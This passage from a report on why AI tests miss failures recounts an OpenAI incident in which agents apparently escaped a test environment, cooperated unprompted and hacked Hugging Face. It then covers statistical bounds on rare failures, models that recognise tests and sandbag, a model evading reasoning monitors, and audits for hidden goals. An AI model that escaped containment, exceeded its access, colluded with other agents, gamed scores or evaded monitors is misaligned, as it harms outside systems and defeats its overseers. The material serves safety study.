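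In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened mainly between 11 and 13 July. The table shows what people at OpenAI knew before and after it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report it published the same day.

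| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised communication, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
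| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected this with its own tests |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July |

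The decision on 27 June not to stop the test is easier to defend than it looks, because the agents were being tested on hacking and the staff expected some suspicious activity. Whether they should have stopped it depends on how many similar alerts had been false alarms. But an internal team had seen agents breaking the rules a month earlier, and anyone who connected the two reports would have had a much stronger reason to stop the test.

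The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew its own infrastructure had been seriously compromised. Staff treated this as a security problem, closing the known gaps and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the improvised communication or understand its significance. The agents regained internet access the day after testing resumed.

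OpenAI could also have noticed sooner. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some other safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible reason for removing a filter that blocks hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the measurement.

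Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Staff had also made general complaints about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The emails are much stronger evidence than these complaints because they concerned a particular weakness and went to people who could have fixed it, whereas almost any large company could find old general complaints in its files.

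Parts of the incident were new. The agents used software flaws that nobody had reported, and agents with separate tasks worked together although nobody had told them to. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training models to work in teams. The cooperation would probably have surprised most engineers in early May, but people inside the company had seen it happen by the end of the month. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could discover unknown flaws, so it was risky to rely on software that was safe only if the models found none. OpenAI also acknowledges that AI systems have long cheated on tasks to earn higher scores, a tendency that led these agents to look for answers elsewhere.

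OpenAI conceded in its blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report has "could have". Mowshowitz pointed out the difference in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. The wording matters because "should" comes close to an admission that a careful company would have responded earlier, not just that it could have.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. The independent AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their summary. For the decisions of May and June, the public still depends largely on OpenAI's account and on the journalists who saw the emails, though official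 inquiries may add to the record.

On the current evidence, this failure was largely avoidable. The signs were specific and became more serious, and the company had a suitable monitor that it did not use. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, which is the best argument for leniency, but a company can be expected to have its staff share such information.

Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The whole industry may have had the same reasonable but mistaken confidence in its test environments. It could equally be that several companies, under similar pressure to release models, took the same shortcuts. Determining which explanation is right would require the other companies' internal records from before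 their incidents.

### Are AI failures normal accidents?

Some researchers expected a different kind of failure, the normal accident. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that AI systems have both of the properties that Perrow thought dangerous, and may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. They are complex because nobody can fully see how they reach a decision, and many are tightly coupled because they act on one another faster than a person can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Viewpoint*, similarly expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads, and think a normal accident will eventually happen.

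The Hugging Face incident partly supports applying Perrow's theory to AI. Many agents influenced one another through a shared service, and when staff blocked one way out, the agents soon found another, as the theory predicts when only a single path to disaster is fixed. But at Three Mile Island the faults combined by chance, whereas the agents kept trying different combinations until one worked. Such persistent search can make an unlikely sequence of events quite likely, so Perrow's explanation needs some adjustment before it applies to systems that pursue goals.

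Maas also thought that opaque systems might give few warnings, because it is unclear what a near miss would look like, but in this case there were several warnings. His observation that developers on a tight deadline find it inconvenient to report anomalies that seem insignificant has held up better.

The GPT-4o update was complex but not tightly coupled. Several changes interacted in a way OpenAI had not expected, but the company restored the old version in about a day. Emergent misalignment fits the theory worst. It comes from one identifiable kind of training, and researchers can reproduce it in different models, whereas a particular normal accident should almost never recur.

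So it seems too sweeping to predict that AI failures in general will be normal accidents. Companies can also use the label as an excuse, because calling a failure inevitable may make them sound as blameless as calling it unforeseeable. Maas instead uses it to propose that regulators look for ways to make systems less opaque, build in more slack, and encourage companies to share incident reports.

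### Why the published cases are a biased sample

These cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is, because the public learns about some failures much more easily than others. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could notice the flattery. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents only after OpenAI's had become news. Companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet, and Maas adds that they may fear revealing how their systems work.

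Researchers have more reason to publish a startling experiment than one that turned out as everyone expected, so laboratory work probably makes surprises look too common. But reports of real accidents probably have the opposite effect, because avoidable accidents leave behind alerts and emails for journalists and investigators to find.

Epistemic failures are also the easiest kind to overlook, since people can't recognise one until they understand its cause. If a fine-tuned model had given a customer malicious advice in 2024, its developer would probably have recorded an isolated glitch, because nobody yet knew that training on bad code could cause this behaviour.

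## How much can passing tests prove about rare failures?

If a developer tests a model 10,000 times for a dangerous behaviour and the model passes every time, that is good evidence that the behaviour is uncommon. But as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, people query language models billions of times a day. At that scale, a behaviour too rare to appear in 10,000 tests can still occur thousands of times a day.

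### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a use picked at random from everything people do with it. Suppose that the tests are representative and independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of another. The model then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which the chance of a clean run drops to 5 per cent, which is the p that solves

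(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than p, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
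|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 10,000 tests may never fail, but the tests cannot distinguish it from one that would fail 300,000 times a day. The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests. Regulators have to decide separately how many failures are acceptable, which depends on the harm each one does.

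If one of the tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The developer will usually fix the fault and test again, but strictly the count of tests then restarts at zero, because the repaired system is a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only a long further run without failure can show that it hasn't. The problem is even bigger for AI models, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its advice about marriage.

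### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

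In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure every ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1,141,550 years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow a test of more than ten copies.

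Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not avoid the problem. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system acted once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 16 days. Chatbots partly fit this exception, because a test question takes only seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At ten seconds a question, 10,000 copies could finish three billion tests in about five weeks. Agents fit it much less well, because the same 10,000 copies would need 34 years to finish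 that many tests if each were an hour-long task.

Someone or something also has to judge the results. Littlewood and Strigini later accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the method of recognising failures can be trusted. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it cannot recognise some kind of failure at all, more tests will not reveal it. False alarms also have to be checked, and a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would leave people with three million to check after three billion tests.

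### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates that belief as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider someone with no prior knowledge of the system. After t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for a further s hours without one is t/(t + s), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, this person would first have to observe a billion of them. Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but nearly all the confidence then has to come from that evidence. In another of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe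 before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

A good track record does not justify such a strong belief. Suppose a company has used the same safety process on ten models and all ten met their target. For someone who started with no view of the process, the chance that the next model will also meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the process will fail. The calculation also assumes that the next model is similar to the earlier ones and that somebody knows the earlier ones met the target. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

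Engineers who work with physical structures can also extrapolate from loads a structure has already carried. A bridge that has carried a 40-tonne lorry will almost certainly carry a 20-tonne one, because the strain on it varies smoothly with the load. Software's behaviour does not vary smoothly in this way. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that one usually cannot infer from a digital system's trouble-free running in one setting that it will work acceptably in a similar one.

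A developer can also reduce failures by adding a second safeguard, but the reduction may be smaller than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses and a monitor misses one case in 1,000, multiplying gives one undetected failure in ten million uses. That figure is valid only if the monitor misses the model's actual misbehavior no more than one time in 1,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested a similar assumption. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A monitor trained on much the same data as the model may well fail on the same inputs.

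### When the tests are not independent

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much can go wrong if they are not. They describe a system by its failure rate, x, and the chance, λ, that one failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − x)^n, as before. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many there are. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing a million tests in a row.

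Real tests are rarely as dependent as that, but a milder version is easy to create by accident. Suppose a developer writes 100 dangerous questions and has a program reword each in 100 ways. If the model treats every version of a question alike, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the upper bound is 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. In practice they count as somewhere between 100 and 10,000, because wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million, but for one innocuous-looking rewording it was 19 per cent.

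Assessors seldom know how much their test results depend on one another. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only beliefs that assessors can defend. An assessor might say how likely various failure rates are, and allow a 5 per cent chance that successes and failures come in clusters. Of all the more detailed sets of beliefs that fit those statements, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test results.

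Their example is a nuclear plant's safety system that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 without a failure would give 99 per cent confidence that the system meets this target, so testing can be practical for moderate targets. A sceptical assessor's confidence at first rises much as it does under the usual assumption, but then it peaks and falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate, because a very long clean run starts to look like evidence that the tests were too easy or that the grader was missing failures.

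This fall is a worst case, because the method assigns all the doubt about clustering to unreliable systems. Salako and Zhao's preliminary work suggests the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some reason to think the software contains no faults. That belief may be reasonable for a short, simple program, but nobody has grounds for it with a frontier model. After some point, a developer would probably learn more from checking the grader and varying the tests than from running more of the same tests.

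### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far count only passes and failures, which wastes information. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe if the tester asks each question once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they took one answer to each question, using the model's most likely choice of words, 1.6 per cent of the questions produced a harmful answer, but 74 per cent produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

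Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that have not yet happened. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a particular query produces an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Their Gumbel-tail method, named after a distribution that statisticians use for extremes such as floods, forecasts how high these will be in a much larger set of queries. It works as follows:

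1. Choose a behaviour and estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test query. One way is to sample many answers to each. A cheaper way is to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, the top score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event.
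4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line, whatever the exact distribution of the lower scores.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line is straight, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 4.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least 13 per cent. So a developer whose worst test query produced the failure one time in 100 could predict that wider use would include a query that produces it about one time in eight.

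Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they create false confidence. Across all set sizes in the worst-query test, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points.

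These results are impressive for such small samples, but the forecasts are still rough. In the worst-query test, the average error was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The researchers also never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test sets. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive. Butler and Finelli had the same worry about the reliability models of their day, which engineers could check only where failures were common enough to observe.

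### How well do the forecasts hold up?

Later researchers have made the first step of the method more efficient and realistic. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead created an unsafe version of the model, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful one to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But an outside evaluator would need access to the model's parameters to use the technique, and the estimates depend on how accurately the grader identifies harmful answers.

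*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a more serious weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user messages labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

Part of the explanation may be that the line is not always straight. Another possibility is that the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose, to use their example, that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. A better forecasting formula would not help if the model's responses to ordinary prompts reveal little about how it responds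 to the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, one with a small language model and one with an agent in a simple grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, such training can make a model more predictable by making it less safe. In one run without their usual safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of the model leaking a secret password rose from about 11 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

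Jones and colleagues' forecasts thus depend on test queries that resemble real ones. The researchers assume this resemblance in their experiments, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the company correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by at least half.

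Even realistic tests are limited by sample size. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could still occur almost 5,000 times a day. Researchers can measure much rarer events by generating prompts artificially, but it is then unclear how the results relate to real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, and cautions that its figures are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a behaviour will occur in practice.

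The forecasts also work only for behaviours that somebody has already identified, because estimating an elicitation probability requires knowing what to look for. In 2024, a company that had fine-tuned a model on insecure code could have forecast how often the model would write more of it, but would have had no reason to forecast how often the model would suggest poisoning a husband.

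## Why can tests miss kinds of failure that nobody has listed?

A test can reveal only the kinds of harm that its conditions allow to happen. If, as Downer reports, assessors tested the engineered soil bacterium SDF20 only in sterile soil, no number of repetitions could have shown what it would do to wheat in living soil. A thousand clean results would have put an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate in sterile soil, but the risk in a field would still have been unknown.

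### How dangerous was SDF20?

Downer dates SDF20 to the 1990s, but its makers described it in a 1989 paper. They had added a gene for producing alcohol to a mutant strain of a common bacterium. Farmers were meant to use it to ferment straw, then spread the leftover sludge on their fields as fertiliser.

In *Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth* (1999), Holmes, Ingham and colleagues added a bacterium with an added gene to containers of sandy soil, half of which held wheat plants. The wheat died, but wheat in soil containing the parent strain, which lacked the gene, survived. The researchers wrote that only further work could show how far the same thing would happen outdoors.

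Two years later, Ingham went much further. In *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony* (2001), she told a royal commission in New Zealand that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved SDF20 for field tests, and that its release could conceivably have killed every land plant. Walter, Berridge and Tribe, in *Evidence in Rebuttal*, found no record of an approval in two American databases, and officials at two US agencies knew of none. Ingham withdrew the claim about approval in an apology that the writer Andrew Porterfield quotes. In the same apology, she called the death of all land plants "an extrapolation from the laboratory evidence" and one possible scenario among others.

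The network that issued the rebuttal represented industry and scientists who support genetic engineering, according to the NZ Herald's *Gene commission to hear rebuttal evidence*. But its best points use the experiment's own figures. The number of bacteria fell a million-fold in eight weeks. The soil contained about 20 micrograms of alcohol per millilitre, roughly one five-hundredth of the level that affects plant growth. The experiment also covered only one variety of wheat in one type of soil, with far more bacteria than Walter and colleagues would expect in nature.

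On this evidence, SDF20 was not close to release, and a worldwide disaster looks very unlikely. The death of the wheat still needs an explanation. Walter and colleagues suggest that the number of added bacteria could have caused it, but the parent strain did not kill the plants when the researchers added it in the same numbers. A test in sterile soil can miss a danger, and a test with a heavy dose of bacteria can exaggerate one, so both kinds of test may have been unrepresentative.

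It is also unclear whether the official tests used sterile soil. In the transcript that Walter and colleagues reproduce, Ingham described a first round of tests in which testers added the bacterium to duck food, fish food and water containing daphnia, a tiny crustacean. None of these first tests included a plant, and only a harmful result would have led to further tests.

If she was right, SDF20 is a weaker example of an epistemic accident than Downer makes it. Fertiliser goes on crops, so a crop was an obvious thing to include in the tests. The commission's chair asked whether the result had been unpredictable or had slipped through a gap in the regulatory process, and Ingham replied that people could understand it only in hindsight. Her written evidence points more towards a gap, because in it she complains that regulators tested living organisms with methods meant for chemical pesticides.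 The EPA did help pay for the Oregon study, though, so it was at least supporting research beyond its required tests.

### How tests of AI differ from real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in frontier AI, where tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave afterwards. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

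Tests miss many failures because use is open-ended, and people phrase requests in ways that testers have not tried. Bengio and colleagues report that a harmful request can get around a model's safety training if it is put in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. A tester who varied the subject of every question would have had little reason to vary the tense. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

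A model tested alone in conversation may also work with a web browser, a company's files and other agents once it is deployed. A mistaken command that would be harmless text in a chat window can delete a database if the model has access to one. Tests of one agent at a time could not have revealed the unprompted cooperation among OpenAI's agents that preceded the Hugging Face incident.

Developers also change models after testing them, and customers fine-tune models or give them new standing instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A company that repeated those tests after such an update would have found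 nothing wrong. As with the models that gave malicious advice after training on insecure code, the training caused failures in areas far from the one it was meant to change.

### Models that recognise a test

An aluminium panel responds to a load in the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model responds to everything in its input, including clues that the situation is artificial, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Experiments have also shown models performing worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

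The problem persists in more recent models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts that Mowshowitz published in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well on those. Of 10,000 clean results, only the 1,000 from unrecognised tests are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound, however many tests are run.

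Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations. They can also vary the clues that a model is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. The problem is now well documented, so a developer who ignored it could hardly claim to be surprised by the result.

### What safety benchmarks look for

Researchers often test models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. It uses a grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous.

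| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Testers look for it and researchers understand it | Offensive language | 170 |
| Known unknown | Testers expect it but do not know what form it will take | New ways to get round a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown known | Researchers have documented it, but safety testers overlook it | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
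| Unknown unknown | Nobody has anticipated it | Agents that begin to follow one another like a herd | 2 |

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords and discarding irrelevant results by hand. They classified the benchmarks in batches, and a second author checked each classification. After about 160 benchmarks, new batches revealed no new patterns, but the researchers continued to 210 to make sure. They call the exact counts indicative, which seems right, because the boundaries between the categories are a matter of judgement. Stopping when nothing new turns up is also a better way to discover which patterns exist than to measure how common each one is.

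The counts may also make the gap look larger than it is. Most benchmarks can be expected to cover risks that somebody has already described, and developers have other ways of looking for problems. But the benchmarks are narrow even for known risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 use only single exchanges, and only 72 include a clear statement of what they leave out. Yu and colleagues also found that weaknesses in tool use and multi-step reasoning remain largely unexplored.

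The row for unknown knowns matters most for deciding blame. These are dangers that specialists have already documented but that safety testers have not added to their tests. Such a failure might surprise a developer, but by the five questions it would look more like negligence than an epistemic accident, because a competent firm could have found the research.

Even when researchers discover an unlisted failure, developers may not start testing for it. Yu and colleagues say a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and others found unanticipated behaviour, including sycophancy. More than two years later, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

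### Assumptions that nobody chose

Machine learning adds more untested assumptions. Boeing's engineers could have written down many of theirs, for instance that the glue would hold and that a crack would turn when it reached a strap. The developers of an AI model also make assumptions when they choose its training data, label the examples and decide how to score its answers. Training then strengthens whatever patterns improve the score. Each pattern is in effect another assumption that what held in the training data will hold in new cases. Nobody has stated these assumptions, so it is hard to design tests for them.

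In 2016, researchers trained a program to tell criminals from other people by their photographs. Critics concluded that it had mostly learned to tell unsmiling faces from smiling ones, because the two groups of photographs came from different kinds of source. Test photographs from the same sources would contain the same difference, so the program could score well without learning anything about crime. It would mistake unsmiling people for criminals if it were used on the public.

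A failure caused by a hidden pattern is not necessarily an epistemic accident, because the developer may well know that training can pick up such patterns. If the developer does hold a false belief, it is more likely to be that the test data differ enough from the training data to expose a bad pattern.

Frontier agents now carry out long and varied tasks, and OpenAI's agents found software flaws that nobody had reported. The view, common a few years ago, that AI could manage only narrow, repetitive tasks and would still need human common sense for anything unusual is out of date. Greater ability makes hidden assumptions more dangerous, because people use the models in more situations and check fewer of their individual decisions.

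### Searching without a list

Testers can look for failures without starting from a list of known ones. In some ways AI is easier to explore than an aircraft or a bacterium, because a developer can copy a model, rerun it from the same starting point and record everything it produces.

Fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly alters prompts to see which versions cause a failure, mostly finds new ways to cause kinds of harm that people already expect. To search more widely, researchers can have a model write many varied test questions, put several agents together and watch how they affect one another, or group a model's answers by similarity instead of using labels chosen in advance. Yu and colleagues cite a study that used grouping to find apparently harmless prompts that drew harmful answers. They also recommend inviting outsiders to report failures, since the people affected by a system may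 notice harms that its designers would not think of.

Auditors have had some success in finding a flaw they had not been told about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model was meant to do whatever it had learned would score highly with the automated graders used in training, whether or not users wanted it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour and studying its internal activity. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not find the goal.

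Anthropic then tried to automate this work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent identified the same model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent. More recent models would probably do better.

These results are encouraging, but the experimenters had planted the flaw themselves, so they could check whether the auditors had found it. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model is sound or the method is too weak. The hidden goal was also present in the model throughout the audit. A failure that appears only when the model gets a new tool, interacts with another agent or receives an update might not exist yet when the auditors look.

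Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal a dangerous tendency before it affects the model's behaviour. That would be especially useful with models that recognise when they are being tested. But Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Researchers identified the internal pattern for GPT-4o's toxic persona only after the model's malicious answers had given them a reason to look for it.

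Testers can at least estimate how incomplete their list is. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing does this by counting the kinds of failure that have turned up exactly once. If testers record 1,000 failures and 20 of them are the only examples of their kind, about 2 per cent of the next failures will probably be of a kind not yet on the list. A high figure is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is reassuring only about failures that testers can recognise and that arise under the same conditions. For example, even complete records of tests on ducks, fish and daphnia would have given no estimate of the danger to wheat.

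## What should a regulator certify when tests fall short?

Test results alone cannot justify certifying a frontier AI system, because they give only a loose estimate of how often rare failures will happen and no estimate for failures the tests could not reveal. Researchers have proposed certifying a failure rate, a written argument that the system is safe, or the company that builds it. A regulator could also approve a limited release and extend it as evidence comes in.

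| What the regulator approves | How it works | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure rate | An authority sets a limit, and the developer shows statistically that the system stays below it | A narrow system that does one task in known conditions | It covers only the conditions that somebody specified |
| A safety argument | The developer argues in writing that the system is safe enough, and a reviewer looks for gaps | A new kind of system that existing rules do not fit | The developer and the reviewer may share a false belief |
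| The developer | Auditors examine how the company makes decisions and uses its models | Avoidable failures that someone at the company could have prevented | A careful company can still be wrong about its technology |
| A provisional release | The regulator allows limited use for a limited time and can withdraw permission | Failures that appear early and do limited harm | The first failure may be catastrophic, or recall may be impossible |

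### A failure rate

Laws on AI generally require developers to keep risks acceptable without saying how much risk is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure to fill this gap. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable chance of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some accidents in exchange for faster travel, and they want the public to debate the value of δ. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ.

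Their example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test works roughly as follows:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly, and make many copies with small changes, such as added glare.
2. For each copy, record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a change of this size would cause a mistake.
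5. Repeat this for a random sample of images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

An outsider can run this test without seeing inside the model and repeat it after every update. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method came within 1 per cent of it in under 16 minutes.

The difficulty is the size of the target. Levy and Perl borrow a limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation. Their margin for error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the measured failure rate were zero, 99 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most δ would require this many images:

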